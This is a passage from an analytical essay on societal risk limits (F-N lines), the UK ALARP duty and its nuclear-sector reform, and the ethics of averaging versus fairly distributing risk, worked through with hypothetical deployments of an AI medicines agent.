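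The national formula suits the medicines agent better than a line for one site. If using the agent is like driving a car, the limit is 100. Deployments A and B both score about 1,100 and Deployment C about 30,850. All three exceed the limit, but the formula ranks Deployment C as by far the worst without needing a minimum accident size. But the result depends heavily on β. With β at 100, the value for mountain climbing, the limit would be 10,000, and Deployments A and B would pass easily.

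Dividing a limit among sites also creates a loophole. Suppose the company described its agent as 100,000 separate services with 100 users each, and the fault in Deployment C killed one user of each service. Every service would have a 1 in 100 chance per year of a single death, exactly what the extended British line allows, even though one bad update would kill 100,000 people.

Dutch flood planners face a version of this problem. Part of the country consists of "dike rings", areas protected by flood defences and high ground, and one storm can flood several of them. The 1953 flood broke through defences in about 140 places, across roughly ten of today's dike rings.

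Suppose two dike rings each have a probability *P* of flooding, and a flood in either would kill *N* people. If they never flood together, the country has a 2*P* chance of losing *N* people. If they always flood together, it has a *P* chance of losing 2*N*. Expected deaths are the same in both cases, and so is the ratio of the probability to the limit if the limit line has a slope of −1. If the slope is −2, that ratio is twice as high when the rings flood together.

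The flood study grouped the dike rings into five water systems and assumed that all the rings in a system would flood together. This assumption considerably raised the estimated probability of the largest disasters on the national curve. Even so, policymakers were proposing to judge each ring separately, mainly because existing standards were set ring by ring and most safety measures affect only one ring.

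HSE defines a "single major industrial activity" as one whose risk is assessed as a whole, which can be a pipeline across the country or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. This definition would make it harder for a company to divide its service into separate activities on paper. By the same reasoning, everybody who receives the same update belongs to one activity, although evidence is needed to establish how often copies of an AI agent fail together.

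### Evans and Verlander's objection

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that limits of this kind are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They object to using a line to decide what is tolerable, but the curve remains a valid description of the risk.

Whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. In Høj's example, the line is 0.01/N. A system with one possible accident that just reaches the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, while a system whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has about 0.075. Both are equally tolerable by this test, even though the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

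The charge of inconsistency concerns what happens when a regulator combines two systems. If each is exactly at its limit, both together should be exactly at their combined limit. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, show that this can fail. Take a limit of 1/N for each system:

- System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each of which kills 10 people. The limit for 10 deaths is 0.1, so it is exactly at the limit.
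- System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each of which kills 100 people. The limit for 100 deaths is 0.01, so it is also at the limit.
- Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people, and their combined limit is 2/10 = 0.2. At 100 deaths, they have 0.01 against a limit of 0.02. They never use more than 55% of what the combined limit allows.

The regulator would judge the same two systems barely tolerable separately but well within the limit together. If both had 50% more accidents, each would fail on its own, but the pair would pass at about 83% of the combined limit.

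Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. The regulator decides how bad an accident with *n* deaths is, written u(n), multiplies it by the frequency f(n) of accidents with exactly *n* deaths, and adds up the results:

expected disutility = f(1)u(1) + f(2)u(2) + f(3)u(3) + …

This method uses the whole curve, and it is consistent because the total for two systems is the sum of their separate totals. But if u(n) is *n*, the result is the expected number of deaths, and Deployments A and C are equal again. If u(n) is *n*², Deployment A scores 1,000 and Deployment C scores 100 million. The regulator still has to decide how much worse a large accident is, and the method only ensures that the regulator applies that decision consistently. The method also cannot distinguish Deployment B from Deployment A, because they score the same whatever u(n) is.

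Defenders of F-N limits mostly reply that they work in practice. The flood study concedes that it may be impossible to derive them from expected utility theory, but says they have proved useful in Dutch policy on hazardous sites. O'Donnell, who compared several measures of societal risk for HSE, lists no significant disadvantages for F-N curves, though he mentions the concern about their validity and cites a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst that considered it. HSE says the method has drawbacks but has been helpful "in the absence of much else".

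These replies show that the lines help regulators find dangerous sites, but they do not resolve the inconsistency. How much this matters depends on how a regulator uses the line. In the Netherlands, an authority has had to explain its decision whether a site falls above or below the line, so it has had reason to look at the whole curve. Using the line as an automatic pass mark would be riskier, especially when applied to an AI company that could decide for itself where one service ends and another begins.

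### Societal risk and AI

There is no agreed limit of this kind for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticises AI companies and safety organisations for filling the gap with their own risk tolerances. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr described an "individual" way of valuing harm, in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Someone who values harm this way would prefer Deployment A to Deployment B.

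Starr thought that democracies combine the individual and societal perspectives, while autocratic and military organisations give too much weight to the societal one. He also associated autocracies with treating an accident's social cost as proportional to its expected direct harm, as an expected-cost budget does. The political label is debatable, since an elected parliament could also choose to count expected deaths. But Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that engineers should estimate risks and leave public institutions to decide what is tolerable, which is roughly what happened with Canvey Island.

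Others want AI companies to state a numerical risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no developer had explicitly done so, and proposes that developers set one, in consultation with the public, until regulators take over. It says the tolerance should eventually be expressed as probability multiplied by severity. Taken literally, this would allow Deployment C whenever it allowed Deployment A, because that product is an expected value.

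The framework's own example avoids the problem by stating the probability and the severity separately, as HSE's point does. It would allow no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. But the example allows the same 10% whether the damage closes one power station or blacks out a country, so the framework would need further points to cover worse attacks.

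*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly recommends stating a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. It gave one company's framework 8% for defining its risk tolerance, because the framework described dangerous capabilities but not how much risk the company would accept.

Copying the numbers from another industry would be difficult. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* finds that limits on societal risk seem to vary more between industries than limits on individual risk do. Some societal limits also depend on benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, used the revenue of aviation companies to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death. This method could undervalue AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

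## Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

Deployment A just meets the British limit on individual risk, and none of its accidents kills more than one person. But British employers must also reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, even when the risks are already within the limits. If this duty applied to the medicines agent, the company would have to look for measures that could prevent some of the agent's 1,000 deaths a year, and justify any decision not to adopt one.

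### From coal mines to three bands

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", an underground passage that miners used. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the leading case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

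In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained in the Court of Appeal that "reasonably practicable" means less than everything physically possible. A mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and need not take the precaution if there is a "gross disproportion" between them because the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner, not an injured miner, has to prove the disproportion. A later judge took Asquith's "risk" to include the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood.

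The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the test "so far as is reasonably practicable" to employers in general, to protect the public as well as workers. Engineers usually call this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance for the nuclear industry, treats the two phrases as interchangeable and stresses that neither means minimising risk at any cost.

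The duty applies in all three of HSE's bands. HSE normally rules out an unacceptable risk even if it is ALARP, and an operator may run a tolerable risk only if it is ALARP. Broadly acceptable risks must also be ALARP by law, although inspectors seldom insist on this. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) points out that ALARP is a legal requirement and the bands are only policy.

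The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety regulation from HSE, marks the boundaries between the bands with two sets of targets. A new plant should at least meet the Basic Safety Levels, which mark the top of the tolerable region. The stricter Basic Safety Objectives mark the point beyond which ONR's inspectors' time is better used elsewhere. Operators must make every reasonably practicable improvement, even after reaching an objective, but they may stop short of the objective if no further improvement is reasonably practicable.

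### Good practice and cost-benefit analysis

Few firms repeat Asquith's weighing of risk against cost for every precaution. They normally start from "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods that control a hazard proportionately. Somebody has already judged these precautions worth their cost, so a firm that follows them can often show that its risks are ALARP without detailed calculations.

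Cost-benefit analysis helps with decisions that good practice does not settle. It expresses the reduction in risk and the cost of achieving it in the same unit, usually money. A measure is reasonably practicable if

K ≤ g × V × N

Here *K* is the yearly cost of the measure, *N* is the number of deaths it prevents a year, *V* is the value placed on preventing one death, and *g* is the disproportion factor. If *g* is 1, the firm must pay for safety up to the point where cost equals benefit. If *g* is higher, it must pay more than the benefit appears to be worth. According to the review, the nuclear industry has taken *g* to be 10 at a Basic Safety Level and 1 at a Basic Safety Objective.

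ONR accepts such calculations only as part of an argument. The review found that nuclear operators rarely make them. Operators calculate risks in detail but seldom calculate costs, and most of their ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments.

According to the government's guidance, only the operator's own risks and sacrifices count towards compliance. Nuclear power may save lives by replacing gas, but a nuclear operator cannot cite those lives as a reason to omit a safeguard. Similarly, the medicines company could not excuse a preventable death by pointing to patients its agent had saved. HSE considers such wider benefits a matter for the government, which can take them into account when it decides how much risk is tolerable.

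### Three measures for Deployment A

The company needs a figure for *V*. British officials use the "value of a prevented fatality", which they base on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department for Transport's figure, which other public bodies also use, is somewhat over £2 million, or roughly $3 million.

Suppose the company could make the agent ask users to confirm the name and strength of a medicine before it acts on a label. This would cost $5 million a year, or 50 cents per user, and prevent 500 of the 1,000 deaths. That is $10,000 per death prevented, about 1/300 of the official value, so the company must do it. This would still be true if users' time were counted. If each user confirmed ten times a year and took ten seconds each time, the total would be about 280,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that would raise the cost to about $21,000 per death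 prevented.

The company could also pay pharmacists to check every task that involves a medicine. This would cost $20 billion a year, or $2,000 per user, and prevent 400 of the 500 remaining deaths. Each death prevented would cost $50 million, about 17 times the official value. That exceeds even a disproportion factor of 10, so the company probably does not have to do it.

Neither result depends on the exact official value. The first measure would be required at any value above $10,000. Even with a factor of 10, the second would be required only at a value above $5 million.

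The choice of factor matters more for measures between these extremes. Perhaps pharmacists could check only the riskiest fifth of those tasks, which would cost $4 billion and still prevent 400 deaths.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death | Required if *g* is 1? | Required if *g* is 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users confirm the medicine | $5 million | 500 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
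| Pharmacists check the riskiest tasks | $4 billion | 400 | $10 million | No | Yes |
| Pharmacists check all medicine tasks | $20 billion | 400 | $50 million | No | No |

With the confirmation step in place, each user's yearly risk would be 1 in 20,000, which is still near the top of the tolerable region. A regulator who used the nuclear industry's factors would therefore probably require the targeted checks, while one who simply compared costs with benefits would not.

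### The multiplier as a price of harm

An expected-cost budget also puts a price on harm. Chittepu and colleagues' phrase "shadow price" is a term from economics for the value of relaxing a limit slightly. If R*(d) is the highest expected reward a policy can achieve under a budget of *d*, the best multiplier is the slope of that function:

λ* = dR*(d)/dd

If the company measured reward in dollars and cost in deaths, λ would be in dollars per death. Suppose one more permitted death a year would let it earn an extra $200,000. Then λ is $200,000 per death, and training would give up no more than that to prevent one. This figure follows from the budget and from how profitable risky behaviour is, so nobody has to decide whether it is the right amount. Under ALARP, the regulator and the company first settle how much should be spent to prevent a death, and that amount determines the level of risk.

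This price falls to zero when the budget is slack. Suppose the company's budget allowed 2,000 deaths a year and its most profitable agent caused 1,000. The agent would then be trained as if preventing deaths were worth nothing, and it would not adopt even the confirmation step, which costs $10,000 per death prevented.

Even with the original budget of 1,000 deaths, training could cancel the benefit of the confirmation step. The step would halve deaths to 500, well within the budget, so λ would fall. If riskier behaviour earned more reward, for instance by finishing tasks faster, training would then favour it until deaths were back at 1,000. ALARP does not allow this trade of safety for speed, because the company would have to show that the time saved was worth 500 lives.

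A developer could bring the two approaches closer by basing a minimum for λ, the penalty per unit of harm, on the official value of preventing a death. But the scores used to train language models are not in dollars or deaths, so the developer would first need a credible way to convert them. A multiplier also influences only how the model behaves, so the company has to identify other improvements, such as better labels or more pharmacists, separately.

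A fixed price per death prevented would not be enough on its own either. If every remaining safeguard cost more than that, the company could comply and still kill thousands of people a year. HSE's framework therefore includes an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost.

### The dispute over gross disproportion

The Supreme Court criticised the test of gross disproportion in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Mrs Baker had lost some of her hearing after working in a noisy knitting factory from 1971 to 1989. As Woods (2011) explains in *Case Comment*, the court decided by three to two that until the late 1980s average employers could rely on an official code from 1972, which recommended a limit of 90 decibels. Meridian and Pretty Polly, two companies that had understood the danger earlier, were potentially liable from 1985.

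In the same judgment, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which simply requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. According to the review, lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding.

The review was the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a group led by the economist John Fingleton that the government had asked to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. In November 2025, the group recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Firms and regulators would consider:

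- the nature of the hazard and how likely it is
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant official guidance
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity

The Taskforce also wanted the government, rather than regulators, to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. Regulators would then treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".

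Its main complaint was that ALARP had become a ratchet, with good performance leading to stricter targets. The nuclear regulator lowered its targets for radiation doses in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though its estimates of the risk had barely changed. Under an expected-cost budget, good performance instead reduces the pressure to improve.

Regulators derive the target for members of the public by assuming that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. A broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year therefore corresponds to 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and the Taskforce argued that a target more than a hundred times lower was far too cautious. This comparison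 is weaker than it looks, because a broadly acceptable risk is tiny by design and the corresponding dose is bound to be small compared with what people already receive. The Taskforce's better argument is that operators treat the figure as a goal and spend heavily to reach it.

Two of its examples come from the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some inspectors also objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a limit of 30 centimetres on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One proposed alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

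These examples support changing how inspectors and operators apply ALARP, but they do not show that the legal test is wrong. The Taskforce itself describes the alternatives to the fuel pool as "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test, properly applied, would already have ruled them out. ONR similarly says the framework supports suitable solutions, but acknowledges that regulators and industry have sometimes interpreted it in ways that led to disproportionate results.

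The legal case for reform is that firms need to know what the law requires, and the courts have been inconsistent. The Taskforce adds that other countries do not use gross disproportion. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), the law firm Burges Salmon welcomed a recommendation that would give effect to Lord Mance's criticism. The firm had an interest in the outcome, since it had proposed a test that was the same in substance as the Taskforce's.

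A factor above 1, however, protects people when a company underestimates a risk or overestimates the cost of reducing it, and a company that does its own calculation is tempted to do both. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, criticise the nuclear reforms more broadly in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argue that the programme rests on assumption rather than evidence, and that its safety risks are played down and its trade-offs denied.

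The Taskforce's proposal about broadly acceptable risks would matter most for services with many users. If 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the plant is expected to kill one of them every 1,000 years, and few further precautions would be worthwhile. The same risk to 10 million users of the medicines agent means 10 deaths a year. If the company could prevent five of them for $100,000, or $20,000 each, the present duty would require it to. Under the proposal, it could refuse unless a regulator found a compelling reason to object.

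### Progress on the reform

The UK government had accepted all the recommendations in principle, and it set out its plans in *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026. It promised that an expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear sector should interpret tolerable risk. The panel would also consider whether regulators should treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP. The government ruled out changes to HSE's general framework and its numerical boundaries, which other industries use.

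The plans for the legal test were less clear. In the main text of the response, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests it would keep the term. In an annex, it promised to clarify the legal definition of proportionality, "having regard to" the Taskforce's suggestions. It intended to consult in the summer and finalise any changes by the end of 2026. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they would clarify how proportionality applied "in nuclear", without reducing protection for workers or the public.

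The reform may affect other industries anyway. In May 2026 the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but gave few details. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by a group of barristers, warns that the Taskforce's version of the test could affect every high-hazard industry covered by the 1974 Act.

Work on tolerability then fell behind schedule. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some key clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

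ONR has moved faster on the parts it controls. It has issued a policy stating that good practice is a regulatory concept, which the law does not prescribe. It has also issued new guidance meant to make safety arguments clearer and more proportionate, as World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes. ONR also consulted on its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain the numerical targets, and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR is supposed to take the panel's conclusions into account in this revision, so the delay could mean that it revises its targets before the government has decided what they should represent.

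### "As far as possible"

European law on medical devices uses stricter wording. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between benefit and risk, and its definition of this requirement does not mention cost.

An agent that sets doses could well count as a medical device. Taken literally, the European wording would require the company to have pharmacists check all medicine tasks, even at $50 million per death prevented, as long as patients did not lose more than they gained. The company might reply that charging patients $2,000 a year would drive away some who benefit from the agent, so the checks would do more harm than good. So cost can still matter through its effect on patients, but a company could not refuse a safeguard merely because it would reduce profits.

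This wording gives patients more protection when a company could easily afford a safeguard that fails a cost-benefit test. However, it gives little guidance on when a company can stop adding checks, since another is nearly always possible. Under ALARP, a regulator and a company can at least argue about the same numbers.

### ALARP for the most capable AI systems

In Britain, operators of hazardous sites often set out their ALARP reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several AI companies have adopted the idea for their most capable models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI usually concentrate on tests of a finished model. They want developers to record how they identify and reduce risks from the start of development until the model is retired.

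Their example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer then also trains the model to reason about safety rules. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

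Feakins and colleagues also suggest that ALARP helps with a difficulty specific to AI. The severity of human extinction seems infinite, so a model with even a negligible chance of causing it seems to pose an infinite risk. They argue that a risk owner could still release the model if the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

But this comparison doesn't work under ALARP if the severity is infinite. Any measure that lowered the probability at all would have an infinite expected benefit, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep adding precautions forever or never release the model. To use ALARP, somebody first has to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

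One possibility is to multiply the official value of preventing a death by the number of people alive. Eight billion deaths at $3 million each come to $24,000 trillion, more than 200 times the world's yearly economic output. A measure that reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in a million would then be worth $24 billion, or $240 billion with a disproportion factor of 10. If it reduced the chance by only 1 in a billion, it would be worth $24 million before applying the factor. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart. The official value is also a poor guide because it reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. It was not meant to cover human extinction, and it leaves out future generations.

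Most British firms avoid this problem by relying on good practice, but AI developers cannot, because little good practice for AI is settled. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in other industries can derive specific safety requirements from regulations and standards, while frontier AI does not yet have an equivalent. Common practice among developers is not necessarily good practice, since they may all be doing too little. Even a sound precaution may not transfer between systems, as the dispute over the boiling water reactor shows. A safeguard designed for a chatbot might be useless for an agent that can change prescriptions.

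*Baker* suggests how a court might treat developers in the meantime. An average employer could rely on the official code, but employers who knew more had to act sooner. By analogy, an AI company whose own tests had revealed a danger could not defend itself by pointing to a weaker industry standard.

ALARP is more useful for cheap precautions, where a rough estimate is enough. In Deployment C, sending each update to 1% of users first would reduce expected deaths from 1,000 a year to about 109, if somebody noticed a fault in that group nine times out of ten. If this cost $100 million a year, each death prevented would cost about $112,000. Even if bad updates were ten times rarer than the company thought, the figure would be about $1.1 million, still well below the official value. The company should therefore stage its updates, even though doing so would prevent no deaths in 99 years out of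 100.

Even with staging, Deployment C would remain far above the British line for large accidents. A regulator applying that line would not let the company continue just because every further precaution was too expensive.

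## May one person's risk be offset by another's safety?

Cost-benefit analysis under ALARP gives every prevented death the same value, whoever would have died. An expected-cost budget also treats deaths as interchangeable, so a company can offset a high risk to some users with a low risk to others. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether this is fair to the people who bear the high risk.

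### The argument for averaging

The argument for treating the three deployments alike is short:

1. Each death counts equally, whoever dies.
2. When comparing deployments, only the expected number of deaths matters.
3. Deployments A, B and C each have 1,000 expected deaths a year.
4. They are therefore equally acceptable.

Few critics dispute that each death counts equally, though some deny that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, attributes this view to Victor Tadros, who argues that two victims are separate people and nobody suffers a double loss. Steuwer replies that a death is just as tragic for the person who dies, however many others die too. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that only the expected number of deaths matters, because someone can regard all deaths as equally bad and still object to how a company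 spreads the risk.

The best-known support for the second premise comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He imagined somebody judging a society who had an "equal probability of being put in the place of any individual" in it (quoted in the online commentary *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*). He argued that a rational person in that position would choose the society with the highest average utility, where utility measures how well a person's life goes.

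Someone equally likely to be any of the medicines agent's users would face the same 1 in 10,000 risk of death in all three deployments. If they care only about that risk, they have no reason to prefer one deployment to another.

But real kidney patients already know which place they occupy. Harsanyi's reasoning also concerns utility rather than deaths, so the fear of patients who know their risk would count too. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Harsanyi's theorems hold when the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, when people may have to form their own estimates. The 1 in 100 chance of a bad update in Deployment C would be an estimate of this kind.

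### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's approach ignores the fairness of the process. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same kidney equally badly, and giving it to either would be equally good. If each outcome has utility *u*, tossing a coin has an expected utility of 0.5*u* + 0.5*u* = *u*, the same as giving the kidney to Ann outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

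Sarin (1983) explains in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* that this preference violates a basic rule of expected-utility theory, which is that replacing one outcome with an equally good one does not change a gamble's value. For the medicines agent, Diamond's objection counts against Deployment B because, unlike Deployments A and C, it does not give every user the same chance of survival.

In *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982), the philosopher John Broome found the standard utility functions incompatible with valuing fairness. He later suggested describing outcomes more fully. "Bob dies after a fair draw" would then be a different outcome from "Bob dies because the doctor simply picked Ann", and expected-utility theory could rank the first above the second. This makes the theory compatible with fairness, but the expected number of deaths is then not all that matters, because unfairness counts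 as an additional harm.

Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When people with equal claims compete for something indivisible, a lottery comes closest to doing this. But equal treatment can be perfectly fair even if nobody gets anything, as Piller notes in *Treating Broome Fairly*. The company could make Deployment B fair in this sense by exposing all 10 million users to the kidney patients' risk of 1 in 100, which would kill about 100,000 people a year. Fairness therefore has to be weighed against the number of deaths and cannot replace it as a consideration.

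### Equal risks and large accidents

A preference for equal risks can also conflict with a wish to avoid large accidents. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) observed that the average risk per person and the expected number of deaths do not promote equal risks. He proved that anyone who prefers equal risks must be "risk prone" about the number of deaths, which means preferring a gamble to a sure outcome with the same expected number of deaths.

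Suppose one person has a 20% risk of death and another has none. They cannot both die, and there is an 80% chance that neither does. If each has an independent 10% risk instead, expected deaths are still 0.2, but the chance that both die rises to 1% and the chance that neither dies rises to 81%. When the risks are independent, the chance that both die is p₁ × p₂, which for a fixed total risk is largest when the two risks are equal. Someone who wants above all to avoid both people dying should therefore prefer the unequal arrangement.

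Sarin uses more extreme versions of this example, each with one expected death:

| How chance decides | Risk to each person | Chance that both die | Similar deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin toss for each person | 50% and 50% | 25% | A |
| One particular person is certain to die | 100% and 0% | 0% | B |
| One coin toss kills both or neither | 50% and 50% | 50% | C |
| One coin toss picks which person dies | 50% and 50% | 0% | None |

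The last row avoids Keeney's conflict, because the risks are equal and two deaths are impossible. Keeney assumed that people's risks were independent, and Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) argue in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this makes his result less relevant to real catastrophes. The last row also illustrates Broome's criticism of Keeney. Exactly one person dies in both the second row and the last, so a utility function that depends only on the number of deaths cannot rank the coin toss above singling somebody out.

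Sarin therefore gives separate scores to the number of deaths, the equality of people's risks beforehand, and the equality of their fates afterwards. With these scores, picking the victim by coin toss is never worse than singling somebody out. The ranking of the three arrangements that use coins depends on how much weight a decision-maker gives to people sharing a fate, compared with avoiding a double death. Somebody who gives enough weight to a shared fate would prefer the toss that kills both people or neither.

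With 10 million users, the conflict Keeney found almost disappears. The standard deviation of yearly deaths is 31.6 in Deployment A and 31.5 in Deployment B, so spreading the risk evenly makes very bad years only slightly more likely. The danger in Deployment C comes from a shared fault, which the company could remove without concentrating risk on anyone.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each member. A majority showed an aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equity as Keeney defined it. But if everybody is equally likely to be the unidentified victim, each person's risk is 1/*N* under both options, so the result is little evidence of whether people would accept the unequal risks of Deployment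 B.

### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, rejects averaging more directly. It holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to every person it affects. People may object on their own behalf, but nobody may add many small complaints together to outweigh one large one, so preventing any number of mild headaches could not justify leaving someone to die.

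Applying this to risk is harder, because a complaint could depend on a person's prospects before the decision (the ex ante version) or on the harm that somebody foreseeably ends up suffering (the ex post version). Frick (2015) developed the ex ante version in *Contractualism and social risk*. Scanlon originally defended the ex post version, as Suikkanen recounts in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, but later changed his position and credited Frick.

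Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the difference with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify.

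Vaccine 2 resembles Deployment A, and Vaccine 3 is a more extreme form of Deployment B. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is best, because some child will almost certainly die under either of the others, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one paralyzed in one leg. On Frick's view, Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 worst.

Frick argues that the choice for a million children should match the choice for one. Suppose full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her an expected value of 8, while Vaccine 2 gives her a 99.9% chance of full health, for an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If she dies, the doctors can say they did what was best for her, given what they knew. They could not say this to a child they knew Vaccine 3 would fail.

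The same comparison for the medicines agent gives:

| | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment A | A 1 in 10,000 risk of death | A death that is almost certain to happen to somebody |
| Deployment B | A 1 in 100 risk of death | A death that is almost certain to happen to somebody |
| Deployment C | A 1 in 10,000 risk of death | A 1 in 100 chance of somebody's death |

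Ex ante contractualists would therefore object most to Deployment B and treat A and C alike. They could still accept B if the agent helped kidney patients enough, for instance by replacing a human service whose errors killed 3 in 100 of them a year.

The ex post column reduces the worst-off person's complaint when harm might not occur, a principle Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should accept. This makes Deployment C the easiest to justify, even though one bad update could kill 100,000 people. Neither version gives extra weight to the size of an accident, so a contractualist who worries about Deployment C would need another reason to rule it out.

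### Objections to both versions

The ex post view is hard to apply to any service with millions of users, because somebody will almost certainly die. Fried (2011) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that if principles forbidding trade-offs between one person's harm and others' benefits covered ordinary risky conduct, they would rule out all action.

The pharmacist checks on every medicine task in Deployment A, for example, would cost each user $2,000 a year and prevent 400 deaths. No user's loss of $2,000 is as bad as a death, so ex post contractualists would have to require the checks. Ex ante contractualists would instead ask whether each user would want to pay. The checks cut a user's yearly risk by 4 in 100,000, which is worth about $120 at the official value of preventing a death. Most users would presumably prefer to keep the money.

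This is also the usual result of cost-benefit analysis. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, sees a dilemma for contractualism. If it counts ex post complaints, most public policy is hard to justify, but a fully ex ante version may recommend little more than adding up costs and benefits. The ex ante view and cost-benefit analysis agree in Deployment A, where every user has the same risk. In Deployment B, the ex ante view counts the kidney patients' risk separately, while cost-benefit analysis adds it to everyone else's.

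Steuwer identifies a problem for ex post contractualists who want to treat policies with the same expected number of deaths alike. In one of his cases, 40 million people each face an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. In another, a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all of them. Both cases have one expected death, but the chance that someone dies is about 63% in the first and 1 in 40 million in the second. Ex post contractualists who discount complaints by their probability therefore can't treat the two cases alike. Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that contractualists must give up equal treatment. Keeping it would make Deployments A, B and C equally acceptable again, as in the argument for averaging.

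Frick's version has trouble when many people face small risks. Rüger describes Frick's case of a trapped miner, Jones, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead cut 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two of them on average. Jones faces certain death, so he has the strongest individual complaint, and Frick would rescue him. If the money could protect 1,000 other miners in the same way, rescuing Jones would mean forgoing 20 expected lives saved, but his complaint would still be the strongest. Frick concedes that his theory goes too far at some point, and would then let the much greater loss of life count as a separate moral reason.

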